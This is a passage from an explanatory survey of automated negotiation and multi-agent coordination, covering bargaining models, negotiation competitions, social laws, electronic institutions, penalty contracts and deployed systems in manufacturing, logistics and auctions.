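The strategy is not quite stable, however. Lecture notes from the University of Freiburg give an example in which two agents divide 5 units. Each starts by asking for all 5, then for 4, then for 3. Their risks are equal in every round, so both keep conceding. In the last round, each offers the other 3, and they toss a coin to choose between the offers, which gives each an average of 2.5. But an agent that expects the other to concede can get 3 by sticking to its demand. If both stick, they get nothing. Endriss explains that the agents can restore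 stability by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, whether to concede. In the Freiburg example, each would have to stick to its demand 20% of the time, and the talks would fail 4% of the time.

Stubbornness causes a worse failure. If agent 2 demands all 5 units and never moves, agent 1 will concede once and then wait, because it is agent 2's turn to concede. Zeuthen's strategy therefore keeps a stubborn opponent from getting everything, but the talks end without a deal and neither agent gets anything.

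It also requires a lot of information. Agent 1 can check whether agent 2 has conceded by consulting its own preferences, but to make a concession itself, it needs to know what agent 2 would prefer. Agents that know this much about each other have little need to bargain. Endriss describes a protocol in which each agent submits a single offer and the one with the higher Nash product wins. Each agent's best strategy is to propose the deal it likes most among those with the highest product. This protocol is stable and efficient and takes only one round, though Endriss asks why anyone would agree to use it.

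With three or more agents, it is unclear what counts as a concession. Endriss compares seven definitions. Under one of them, any new offer that is better for at least one other agent counts. The talks may then never end, because an agent can keep switching between two offers, each preferred by a different opponent.

### The cost of delay

In the monotonic concession protocol, agents concede to avoid a breakdown. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied agents that concede because a later agreement is worth less to them. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and the other player either accepts or makes the next proposal. Each player has a discount factor, *d1* or *d2*, that measures patience. If a player's factor is 0.9, a slice in the next round is worth 90% as much to that player as the same slice now.

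Let *x* be the share player 1 keeps when it is player 1's turn to propose, and *y* the share player 2 keeps when it is player 2's turn. Player 2 will accept any offer that is at least as good as waiting a round to get *y*. Player 1 therefore offers *d2* × *y* and keeps *x* = 1 − *d2* × *y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *d1* × *x*. Solving the two equations gives the share of the player who goes first:

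*x* = (1 − *d2*) ÷ (1 − *d1* × *d2*)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first player gets 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53%, and the second gets 47%. They agree immediately, since each can work out what would happen if they didn't. Patience matters more than going first. If player 2's factor falls to 0.8, player 1's share rises to 71%. If player 1's factor falls to 0.8 instead, its share falls to 36%. The outcome is more extreme if each round of delay has a fixed cost instead. Player 1 then gets the whole pie if its cost is lower than player 2's, and only an amount equal to player 2's cost if its own is higher.

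People don't bargain quite as Rubinstein's model predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome, and that players tended to refuse unfair offers. Programs can follow the equilibrium exactly, but only if they know each other's discount factors. Companies have good reason to keep these secret, along with their deadlines and the worst terms they would accept.

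In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) assumed that agents don't know each other's preferences. Their model came from a system for British Telecom in which agents representing sales, design, legal and other departments, as well as outside contractors, negotiated over the work of preparing a customer's quote. They reasoned that an agent without this knowledge can't maximise a Nash product but can decide how quickly to concede as its own deadline approaches.

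Suppose a buyer will pay between $100 and $200. In the simplest version of their formula, its offer after time *t*, with a deadline at *T*, is:

offer = 100 + 100 × (*t* ÷ *T*)^(1/β)

The number β sets the shape of the curve. If β is below 1, the agent hardly changes its offer until the last moment. This is called a Boulware tactic, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and refusing to change it. If β is above 1, the agent is a "conceder" and quickly moves its offer to its limit.

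| Share of time used | Boulware (β = 0.2) | Steady (β = 1) | Conceder (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 50% | $103 | $150 | $187 |
| 90% | $159 | $190 | $198 |
| 100% | $200 | $200 | $200 |

Other tactics adjust offers as a resource runs out or copy the other side's concessions, and an agent can combine several by taking a weighted average. For example, if a time-based tactic gives a price of $180, an imitative tactic gives $172, and the agent weights the first three times as heavily as the second, it will ask for $178.

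Faratin and colleagues tested nine groups of tactics against each other in 200 randomly generated settings. The agents negotiated only about price, and a deal was always possible. The researchers expected stubborn "Boulware" tactics, which concede little until near the deadline, to earn the most when deadlines were long, but agents that conceded at a fairly steady rate did best. Boulware agents did well from the deals they made but made far fewer of them. The two sides could have different deadlines, so an agent that waited until its own deadline might find the other had already left. When agents were charged for each message, Boulware agents did even worse than conceders because they sent so many.

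This advice is useful to designers, but it does not give the kind of guarantee that Rosenschein and Zlotkin wanted, because how well a tactic does depends on which tactics it meets. If most agents concede quickly, a stubborn agent will do well, so a designer who knows this may no longer want a steady tactic.

### What the negotiation competition showed

Since 2010, researchers have entered agents in the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). Each agent negotiates with all the others under a fixed protocol and deadline. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) notes that the agents' preferences are private and don't change. Scenarios may involve several issues, so an agent has to work out from another agent's offers which issues that agent cares about.

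Hand-written rules have done well in negotiation competitions. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) reports that most of the competition's entrants, including the winners, are rule-based, though it also calls the tasks relatively simple. In 2024, the same agent came first both for its own utility and for the Nash product, which suggests that an agent can pursue its own interests without sacrificing joint gains. Newer agents aren't always better. In one track of the 2025 supply-chain league, where agents negotiate for simulated factories, ANAC (2025) also ran the previous year's winner, which scored 1.0915, just above the best new entrant's 1.0896.

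ANAC's organisers have made its tasks harder. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, describe an edition that focused on supply chains and on agents that have to make several related deals. Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag (2025), in *Automated Negotiation League 2025*, illustrate the second task with the example of Claire, who wants to have dinner with two friends on separate evenings. She phones one friend and then the other. Tuesday is her best single evening, worth 0.7, but any pair of evenings that includes it is worth only 0.3, while Monday and Wednesday together are worth 0.9. If she treats the first call as a separate negotiation, she will ask for Tuesday and spoil the second. The Automated Negotiation League drew 17 entries, according to ANAC (2025).

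In 2026, ANAC's main league rewarded deception. *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives the example of Anna and Bart dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If both are honest, she might get the cherries and he might get the bananas, with the apples split between them. But if Anna pretends she also likes bananas best, she can "give up" the bananas in return for all the cherries and apples, and Bart will think he has done well.

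The agents took turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's model, but with a known limit on the number of rounds. Each agent scored up to one point for how much its deal improved on its outcome without a deal. The two agents also split another point in proportion to how accurately each had guessed the other's ranking of the possible deals. For example, if A's guess had an accuracy of 0.8 and B's had 0.4, A received two-thirds of the point. An agent could therefore gain by guessing its opponent's preferences accurately and by making its own hard to guess.

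*Rules of Encounter* aimed to make deception pointless, but three decades later the field's main competition awarded points for it. These are compatible because the proofs of honesty apply only to particular mechanisms and domains, which don't include free bargaining over several issues with private preferences. The competition let agents mislead their opponents but prohibited exploiting bugs in the software, and its board enforced that rule by disqualification.

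The 2026 edition ended in Bremen in August, and ANAC (2026) is preparing the next one for Kyoto in August 2027. The Kyoto edition will add a league in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party. For the existing human-agent league, ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026) invites agents that exchange text as well as offers with a person, to inform or influence that person.

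### Giving reasons

The bargaining models above don't allow for this kind of influence. An agent may conceal or lie about its preferences, but no offer from the other agent will change them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that goals are fixed, and they contrast this with the work of Katia Sycara, who studied how agents could get each other to change their goals while negotiating. Her approach was an early form of argumentation-based negotiation, in which agents support their offers with reasons.

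Sycara's program PERSUADER, from the 1980s, mediated simulated disputes between a company and a union. It looked for a similar dispute in its records and adapted the settlement from that case. If one side rejected the proposal, PERSUADER could revise it or look for an argument that would make that side value it more. For example, it could warn a union that a large pay rise would lead the company to cut jobs.

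Suppose the union scores each proposal with a weight of 0.7 on pay and 0.3 on jobs. Proposal A scores 0.9 on pay and 0.3 on jobs, and proposal B scores 0.5 on pay and 0.9 on jobs. The union prefers A, by 0.72 to 0.62. If the warning persuades it to weight pay and jobs equally, it will prefer B, by 0.70 to 0.60, even though the company has not improved its offer. A warning can also work without changing the weights, by showing the union that it had overestimated how many jobs would survive under A.

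Arguments can therefore lead agents to deals they would not find by exchanging offers alone. For example, one of the two agents has orders to rewrite a program in a new language, and the other has orders to keep it in the old one. If the second explains that its principal only needs one old component to keep working, the first can leave that component alone and rewrite the rest.

This flexibility gives up the guarantees of Nash's solution and the VCG mechanism. Both start from fixed preferences, so they can't determine which deal is best when the talks themselves change what the agents want. An agent that responds to reasons also gives its opponent one more thing to lie about. PERSUADER could rely on a library of past disputes and a model of each side's goals, but designers of agents for open markets would have to supply some way to judge whether a stranger's argument was sound. Only the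 union's members have the authority to decide that jobs matter more than they had thought. An agent bargaining for them can correct its beliefs about what a deal would do, but it stops representing them if it lets the company's agent change its priorities.

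## How did earlier systems keep agents to the rules?

Most bargaining models assume that agents will keep their agreements, but people who build working systems need a way to make them do so. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers tried writing restrictions into every agent in advance, passing all messages through a program that blocks forbidden ones, and letting agents break a contract by paying a fixed penalty.

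### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, were thinking of a Stanford project that planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in one building. Members of the department would each program their own, so nobody could plan all the robots' movements together. Two robots about to collide could negotiate, but in a busy building they might have to do so at every step. A social law instead restricts agents' actions in advance so that they can pursue their goals without interfering with one another. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the corridor, no two will meet head-on, so they don't need to negotiate who gives way.

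A law can also restrict agents too much. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also stop robots from reaching their destinations. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore defined what makes a law useful. The designer lists the situations that an agent may need to reach or start from, such as being at the charging point or in the mail room. A law is useful if an agent in any of these situations has a lawful plan that is certain to bring it to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. The ban on movement fails this test. Having no law usually fails it too, because another robot may block the way.

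They worked out several laws for robots on a square grid, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is, and two robots on the same square have collided. The first law is for robots that can't sense each other. It requires every robot to keep moving along a single loop that passes through all the squares. On a 4 by 4 grid, the robots visit the squares in this order and then return from 16 to 1:

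| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second row | 5 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Third row | 10 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| Bottom row | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

The robots all move at once, so they stay the same distance apart along the loop and can't collide. The law is useful because every robot eventually reaches every square, but it wastes a lot of time. A robot on square 7 that needs to get to square 6, right beside it, has to make 15 moves. On a 100 by 100 grid, a trip like this would take 9,999 moves.

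Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can do much better. Another of the laws divides the grid into blocks with one-way lanes around them, and gives priority at each junction to the robot that arrived first. Robots choose their own routes along the lanes, but inside the block that contains their destination they must follow a fixed pattern and may have to wait for others to finish. On a large grid with few robots for its size, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n*, where *n* is the number of squares along one side. A trip of *n* steps can therefore take up to about three times as long as on an empty grid. Long trips use hardly any extra energy, because a robot can switch itself off while it waits.

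Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of what the agents can do and where they may need to go. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning a computer can quickly check a proposed law, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The search is hard because restrictions interact. Forbidding one action may make a second action reliable, but an agent may need the first action somewhere else. With 30 actions, each either allowed or forbidden, there are about a billion possible laws.

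The search is fast if, for example, agents have few options in each situation, the designer's list has a fixed maximum length, and agents can get between any two situations on it by a short plan in which nothing depends on chance. Making laws more expressive doesn't necessarily make the problem much harder. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer allowed the conditions in a law to refer to what groups of agents can bring about, and found that the problem was still NP-complete. A slow search may be acceptable because the designer only has to do it once, before the agents start work, unless the agents or their surroundings change.

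All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz listed this among the harder assumptions to relax, and asked how vulnerable their societies would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when agents have different designers, it may be irrational for some of them to follow a given law. He therefore looked for stable laws, which no agent gains by breaking. Keeping to the right is stable because a robot that moves to the left will run into oncoming robots, but a rule that two agents take turns on a server is unstable because an agent that hasn't finished its job gains by keeping the server past its turn.

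### Electronic institutions

Designers who can't count on agents to obey the rules can put software between them to enforce those rules. Researchers in Spain, including Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra, Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar and Marc Esteva, developed this idea under the name "electronic institutions". Noriega's 1997 thesis on auctions used a fish market as its model, and the group later built general tools. A designer draws an institution's rules in a graphical editor, ISLANDER, and a second program, AMELI, applies them to the participating agents, which strangers may have written in any programming language.

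*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) uses a commodity market as an example. Every agent has a role, which determines where it may go and which messages it may send. The market consists of scenes, which are conversations with their own rules. In the "meeting room" scene, traders tell a trade manager what they want to buy or sell. When enough of them want to trade the same commodity, the manager opens a "trade room", where they take on the roles of buyer and seller and hold an auction. The rules also set how many agents of each role a scene needs before it can start.

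The rules of a scene specify, at each point in the conversation, which messages may come next, who may send them and what happens if nobody sends one in time. The rules can also refer to earlier messages. For example, once all the bids and offers in a round are in, they may allow buyers to accept only the lowest offer.

Agents in the institution never communicate directly. AMELI assigns each one a governor, a program that carries all its messages. To make a bid, a buyer sends it to its governor, which forwards it to the scene manager, the program that manages the scene. The scene manager checks the bid against the flow chart and the conversation so far. If the bid is valid, the scene moves on, and the manager sends the bid to the recipients' governors, which deliver it. If the bid is invalid, the buyer's governor reports the failure and the recipients never receive it. In one run of the market,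 a buyer named BIGWire tried to demand 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected the message.

Governors also keep a record of what agents owe. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor adds an obligation to pay and removes it once the buyer has paid.

### Blocking or punishing

The rejected bid is an example of regimentation, which means enforcing a rule by making the forbidden action impossible. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* ("where there is a law, there is a penalty"), by Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, contrasts this with leaving agents able to break a rule and responding when they do.

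Regimentation is preferable when a single violation could do serious damage and a program can recognise it in advance. For example, it is better to stop an agent from deleting the only copy of another agent's results than to fine it afterwards. Regimentation also works on agents that are indifferent to punishment. But the rule has to be precise enough for a program to apply, and it allows only the exceptions its designer thought of. If a lock reserves a server for agent B after midnight and B's job crashes, the lock will keep agent A out while the server stands idle. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007), in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, objected that most existing systems relied on constraining behaviour, which severely limited agents' autonomy.

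Blocking messages also helps little when a rule requires an agent to do something. A governor can stop a buyer from sending an invalid bid, but it can't make the buyer send money. The governor could punish a buyer that doesn't pay by refusing to let it trade again until it does. The institution can avoid the problem by taking a deposit before the auction and paying the seller out of it.

Sanctions are better suited to rules that have legitimate exceptions, and to rules that nobody can apply before seeing the results, such as a ban on careless work. However, sanctions depend on detecting violations and on agents having something to lose. If an agent gains 50 by running its job past midnight, a fine of 200 will deter it only when the system catches more than a quarter of violations. No fine will deter an agent that has no money in its account, or one that can abandon its account and come back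 under a new name.

### Leaving a contract for a price

Penalties are not always meant to prevent violations, because both parties to a contract sometimes do better if one of them can break it. In Smith's Contract Net, a manager could cancel a contract without paying compensation, because the contractor belonged to the same system and had no interests of its own. Contracts between self-interested agents were normally binding, even if one agent later found a better option.

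A contract can specify what each agent must do in every possible future, but such contracts quickly become very long. And if only one agent can observe an event, it may lie about whether the event happened. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) proposed a simpler contract that either agent can leave, without giving a reason, by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance.

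In one of their examples, applied here to a delivery, a client wants to hire a haulier who has room for only one job. Before the delivery is due, the client will find out how much someone else would charge for it, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The haulier will find out how much another job would pay, which could be anything from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the client will pay 50 on average and the haulier will earn 55. No binding contract can benefit them both, because the client won't agree to pay more than 50 and the haulier won't accept less than 55.

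Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, and the client can leave the contract by paying 26.25 and the haulier by paying 30. Each learns its own alternative but not the other's. They then decide at the same time whether to leave, and both pay if both leave.

| | Client's average cost | Haulier's average income |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 55 |
| Binding contract at 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Contract with penalties | 44.94 | 59.81 |

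With penalties, the client and the haulier both do better than they would with no contract, by a total of nearly 10, because they can rely on the contract when their alternatives are poor and leave it when one of them has a very good alternative. Suppose another haulier offers to do the delivery for 10. The client leaves, pays 36.25 including the penalty of 26.25, and saves 16.25. If the first haulier's other job pays 40, the penalty brings its total to 66.25, so it gains too.

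Leaving a contract does not always raise total value. If the first haulier's other job pays only 5, it ends up with 31.25 instead of 52.5, and this loss of 21.25 is more than the client saves. The argument for penalties is therefore about average results. Sandholm and Lesser proved that, for any binding contract, some contract with penalties gives both agents a better average result if the possible values of their alternatives are limited and one of two conditions holds. Either there is some chance that the client's alternative will cost less than the haulier's pays on average, or there is some chance that the haulier's alternative will pay more than the client's costs on average. Contracts with penalties also never have to be worse than binding ones, because a high enough penalty will stop either agent from leaving.

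Agents don't always leave when they should, because each may hope that the other will leave first and pay the penalty. Suppose the client's alternative costs 24. Leaving would cost it 50.25 including the penalty, less than the contract price. But there is an 18% chance that the haulier will leave, which would free the client from the contract and earn it 30. With that chance included, the client's average cost is about 42 if it stays and 45 if it leaves, so it stays. It will leave only if its alternative costs less than 20.50. By the same reasoning, the haulier will leave only if its other job pays more than 90.24, although any job that pays over 82.5 would cover the penalty and leave it better off.

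If the client could hire someone else for 24 and the haulier could take another job paying 85, both therefore stay in the contract. Together, they would have been better off by 61 if either had left. The averages in the table already account for this behaviour, so the contract is still worthwhile.

The order in which agents announce their decisions matters too. An agent that has to go first is even more reluctant to leave. If it does leave, the second agent stays and collects the penalty. Otherwise, the second leaves whenever its alternative is worth paying the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser generally favoured announcing in turn, because this makes the outcome easier to predict. But without a trusted third party, both agents will want to go last. To prevent this, they can exchange encrypted decisions and release the keys only after both have arrived, so that neither can see the other's decision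 before making its own.

Penalties also help with the problem of open bids in the Contract Net. A haulier can bid for several loads on rough estimates, and if it wins too many, it can pay to leave the least profitable contracts. Agents can then end up repeatedly leaving contracts and signing similar ones, but penalties that rise over time discourage this. Andersson and Sandholm (2001), in *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents*, compared different penalties and found that low but nonzero ones worked best in every setting they tried.

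### Actions outside the institution

A penalty clause works only if someone can collect the penalty. An agent that stops work and refuses to pay avoids the penalty unless the market holds its deposit or a court can make its principal pay. Social laws have a similar limit because they restrict only the robots whose programmers have adopted them.

Electronic institutions come closest to forcing agents to comply, but they control only the messages that pass through their governors. Two sellers could agree by email to keep their prices high and then submit offers that follow every rule of the auction. AMELI can control bidding because a bid has no effect until a scene manager accepts it, but a file on an ordinary server changes as soon as any program with access writes to it. If two agents negotiate through governors over who may edit a file, and both have the server's password, the loser can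 still overwrite the file.

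## Where did the earlier protocols succeed?

One of the best-documented negotiation protocols ran on a factory line at the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. A machine on such a line can work only on the parts that the conveyor brings it, so it can't go ahead anyway after losing a negotiation, as an agent on a shared server often can.

### Machines that bid for parts

DaimlerChrysler wanted a line that would keep running when a machine broke down, so each step had at least two machines that could do it. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) describes how the company's system, Production 2000+, chose the next machine for each part through an auction much like the Contract Net. Every part has its own agent, which announces the remaining operations whenever the part leaves a machine. Each machine that can do the next operation replies with the number of parts it is already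 responsible for and the operations it could do in a row. The part goes to the machine with the fewest parts, or, if there is a tie, to the one that can do more operations.

A machine's count includes finished parts that don't yet have a next machine to go to. If a machine near the end of the line is slow, finished parts pile up at the machine before it, which reaches its limit and stops bidding. The backup spreads this way to the start of the line, where the loader feeds in fewer parts, without any program having to work out where the bottleneck is.

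These limits could bring the line to a standstill. Suppose two machines are full, and each holds a finished part that only the other can process next. Neither will bid, so both wait forever. Bussmann and Schild therefore let full machines bid with a warning. A part that has to go back up the line and has no other bid can require a full machine to take it. Bussmann and Schild proved that the line can then never lock up.

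In a simulation with 36 machines and real data on products and breakdowns, the line made 70.54 parts an hour, 99.7% of the theoretical maximum. DaimlerChrysler's existing lines reached at most 75% of theirs. In 1999 the company installed the system alongside a cylinder-head line in Stuttgart, and tests there came close to the simulated results. It stayed in use for five years, until the end of that product's life.

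Bussmann and Schild saw no need for a strategy-proof auction, because all the agents were "designed by one single authority" and nothing could be gained by misreporting a machine's queue.

### Trucks and tankers

Logistics companies also used agents to plan work under one management. *Crossing the Agent Technology Chasm* (Munroe, Miller and colleagues, 2006) collects nine case studies of commercial agent systems, including LS/ATN, a truck-scheduling program from the Swiss firm Whitestein Technologies. Each of its agents manages the trucks in one region. The system assigns each new order to the truck that can carry it at the least extra cost, then exchanges orders between trucks as long as this lowers the total cost. Sandholm's delivery companies traded in much the same way, but in LS/ATN one company pays for all the trucks, so the agents don't have to agree on a price.

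Neagu, Dorer and colleagues, in *LS/ATN*, compared the program's plans with those of human dispatchers for about 3,500 real orders. The program's plan cost 11.7% less and used 25.5% fewer vehicles. These figures come from staff at the vendor, Whitestein, and from planning the same orders again, not from trucks on the road. Whitestein typically guaranteed customers savings of only 4% to 6%. The result also depends on how punctual the trucks have to be. When the program allowed about as many late pickups and deliveries as the dispatchers did, its plan covered 8.3% less distance than theirs, but when it met every time limit, its plan covered 1.7% more.

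LS/ATN was in daily use at one large customer, ABX Logistics, though dispatchers made the final decisions. Its designers also tested more complicated deals between agents. Negotiations among three or four regions took much longer than those between two and improved the final plan by less than 0.1%, even though simple deals can, in theory, leave agents stuck.

Tankers International, which ran 46 very large oil tankers, worked with the firm Magenta Technology on another of the nine systems, a program to match ships with cargoes. The second version took about 14,000 hours of work and was still in testing when Munroe and colleagues described it, so there were no measured savings.

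*Comparison of agent-based scheduling to look-ahead heuristics for real-time transportation problems* (Mes, van der Heijden and van Harten, 2005) also used Vickrey's second-price auction, with trucks bidding for each order, but this was a study and not a working system.

### Robots that share out tasks

In the early 2000s, two university research demonstrations used auctions to coordinate real robots. In MURDOCH, from the University of Southern California, one robot watched a box and auctioned the jobs of pushing its left and right ends. Contracts were short, so if one pusher failed, the watcher could soon give its job to the other. TraderBots, from Carnegie Mellon University, let robots resell tasks to each other. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, used robots in warehouses on a much larger scale, but a central program assigned their jobs.

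An auctioneer is a weak point when robots are out of range of each other or may be lost. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed it. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm, robots exchange messages only with their neighbours and work out the winners themselves:

1. Each robot builds a bundle of tasks. It first picks the task that would add most to its score, then the one that would add most given the first, and so on up to its limit. Its bid for a task is the amount the task adds. It skips any task for which it can't beat the highest bid it has heard of.
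2. Each robot sends its neighbours a list of the highest bid it knows of for every task, with the name of the bidder. The neighbours update their own lists and pass them on.
3. A robot that has been outbid on a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would be doing the first task.
4. The robots refill their bundles and repeat the process until nothing changes.

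Suppose two drones have to photograph three sites, and each can visit at most two. The table shows how much each site would add to a drone's score.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A, with an empty bundle | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Drone A, with site 1 in its bundle | – | 25 | 10 |
| Drone A, with site 2 in its bundle | 35 | – | 18 |
| Drone B, with an empty bundle | 60 | 30 | 35 |
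| Drone B, with site 1 in its bundle | – | 15 | 20 |

Both drones start with site 1, for which A bids 50 and B bids 60. A then adds site 2 for 25, and B adds site 3 for 20. When they compare lists, A drops site 1 because B's bid is higher. It also drops site 2, because its bid of 25 assumed it would visit site 1. With an empty bundle, A now bids 40 for site 2. Site 3 would add only 18 for A, which doesn't beat B's bid of 20. The next exchange changes nothing, so A takes site 2 and B takes the other two. Their total of 120 is the best possible.

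The algorithm sometimes does worse than this, but Choi and colleagues proved that the total is always at least half of the best possible. Suppose each drone can visit only one site. Site 1 is worth 10 to A and 9 to B, and site 2 is worth 9 to A and nothing to B. A wins site 1, for a total of 10, although the opposite assignment would give 18. As in the Contract Net, an early choice rules out a better assignment, but here the loss is limited. Giving site 1 to A rules out two other useful matches, B with site 1 and A with site 2. Neither can be worth more than 10, or the drones would have chosen it first.

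The proof requires that the tasks a robot has already taken never make another task more valuable to it. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) calls this condition diminishing marginal gain. Delivery routes often break it, as the two parcels for one distant town did. The robots must also bid honestly and be able to reach each other, directly or through intermediaries. Later versions need fewer messages. One that transmits only in response to certain events cut communication by 52% with no loss in performance, according to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026).

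Lost messages remain a problem. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compared six methods in simulation. As communication got worse, a version of the bundle algorithm designed for robots that act at different times sometimes failed to reach a usable, settled assignment. Only two methods reached one in every condition. In one of them, each robot estimates everyone's costs and calculates the whole assignment itself instead of bidding.

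### What it costs to survive failures

In *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments*, Noack, Marsh and Shekh (2015) measured what happens when agents are lost but messages always arrive, using simulated agents that had to destroy a set of fixed targets. They compared the Contract Net, in which the announcing agent picks the winner, with a distributed version in which every agent sends its bid to all the others and each works out who has won. A hybrid starts with the Contract Net and switches to the distributed version when agents stop replying.

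| | Contract Net | Distributed version | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no agents lost | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Tasks completed, announcing agent always destroyed | 0% | 90.7% | 87.3% |
| Messages, 20 agents and 20 tasks, none lost | 833 | 7,956 | 1,221 |
| Messages, 100 agents and 100 tasks, none lost | 19,592 | 997,790 | 30,108 |

The plain Contract Net is the better choice when losses are unlikely. In the distributed version, every agent must message every other agent for each task, so the number of messages grows quickly. With five times as many agents and tasks, the total rises about 125-fold, compared with about 24-fold for the plain Contract Net.

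No version could cope when an agent was lost after winning a task. Smith's original design lets a manager announce such a task again, but the versions in this test had no time limit after which the manager would do so. Noack and colleagues suggested adding a time limit or using separate agents to watch for failures.

### Auctions between rivals

The systems above mostly divided work within a single organisation. Auctions have also worked between competitors, on a much larger scale. In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on several items as a package. For example, a haulier might charge $600 to take a load from Lyon to Milan and $600 to bring another one back, but only $800 for both, because the truck wouldn't return empty. A central program then finds the best combination of bids.

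Sandholm, whose TRACONET agents had traded deliveries one contract at a time, later founded CombineNet, a company that ran auctions like this for large buyers. He reported in 2007 that it had handled $35 billion of purchasing and, by its own figure, saved its customers $4.4 billion.

The US Federal Communications Commission used a related method in 2016 and 2017 to move airwaves from television to mobile phones. It offered stations falling prices to go off the air. Whenever a station refused the latest price, the commission had to find it a channel that didn't interfere with its neighbours. Before each price cut, software checked whether the station could still be given such a channel, and if it couldn't, its price stopped falling. The owner of a single station could do no better than to keep accepting until the price fell below what the station was worth to it. The commission paid 175 stations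 about $10 billion and sold the airwaves for nearly $20 billion.

People decided the bids in these auctions, and software mainly chose the winners. In online advertising, software also does the bidding. An advertiser can give Google a goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible for $1,000 a day, and Google's software bids for that advertiser against others. Google runs the auction and these bidding agents, so advertisers have to trust it with both.

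### How typical were the successes?

Companies are more likely to publicise systems that work, so a list of successes can mislead. In 2012, researchers asked people across the field to nominate applications of agent technology and searched conference papers for more. They found 152. Of these, 46 were or had been in operational use, 55 had been tried in real settings and another 46 were prototypes that had gone no further. These figures probably overstate the success rate, since people tend to nominate projects they are proud of. The researchers also followed up eight well-known systems from 2004 and 2005. Four were still in use, including those from Whitestein and Magenta, three were not, and the researchers could not find out what had happened to the eighth.

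Working systems were most common in telecommunications, manufacturing and logistics. The review *Industrial deployment of multi-agent technologies* (2008) concluded that industry had not yet used the full potential of multi-agent technology. Wooldridge and colleagues write that parts of it succeeded in niches, but that it never became a general way of building software.

In *Multi-Agent Systems' Negotiation Protocols for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Calvaresi, Appoggetti and colleagues reviewed the protocols and found that they lacked real-time compliance, meaning they could not guarantee a result within a strict time limit. This makes them unsuitable for a device such as an insulin pump, which can't wait for a negotiation to finish.

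### What the successes had in common

The systems that worked shared four features. Either one organisation owned all the agents, or a market operator could make its decisions binding. Messages had fixed meanings and referred to specific things, such as an operation, a delivery or a channel. Agents could put a number on the burden of each option, whether in queue length, distance or money. Agents also had little opportunity to get what they wanted outside the protocol. For example, a machine can't take a part that has gone elsewhere, and a phone company can't lawfully use airwaves that it didn't win.

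One possible counterexample is a car insurance system built by the Dutch firm Acklin, whose agents exchanged information about accident claims between insurers in the Netherlands, Germany and Belgium. No single company owned all the agents. However, Munroe and colleagues explain that Acklin deliberately left out any ability to negotiate. The agents only requested and returned data about particular claims. This is the system that the 2012 researchers could not trace.

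The television auction is a better counterexample to the fourth feature. Before it began, investors bought groups of stations. An owner of several could keep one out of the auction to raise the price of the others, and the rule that made honesty the best choice for someone who owned only one did not prevent this. The auction still moved the airwaves to new users, though perhaps at a higher price, so a protocol can succeed despite some action outside it.

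The four features also don't guarantee that anyone will want the system. Production 2000+ had all of them and worked well for five years, but DaimlerChrysler never built a second one. Its main advantage was handling almost any mix of products, but the company rarely made more than two or three major variants on a line at once. Simpler equipment gave similar gains in output for less money.

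## Why did open agent negotiation stall?

DaimlerChrysler's agents could understand one another because one company had designed them all. Many researchers in the 1990s hoped that agents from different makers would find one another on the internet, ask for offers and make deals. Huhns and Singh (1997), in *Conversational Agents*, expected the web to fill with agents for users, services and data sources, some collaborating and others competing for goods. These agents would need a common language, and two projects tried to supply one.

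### KQML and FIPA

An agent communication language is a standard format that labels each message with the action the sender performs by sending it, such as "request" or "propose". The idea comes from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats some utterances as actions. For example, a justice of the peace marries a couple by declaring them married.

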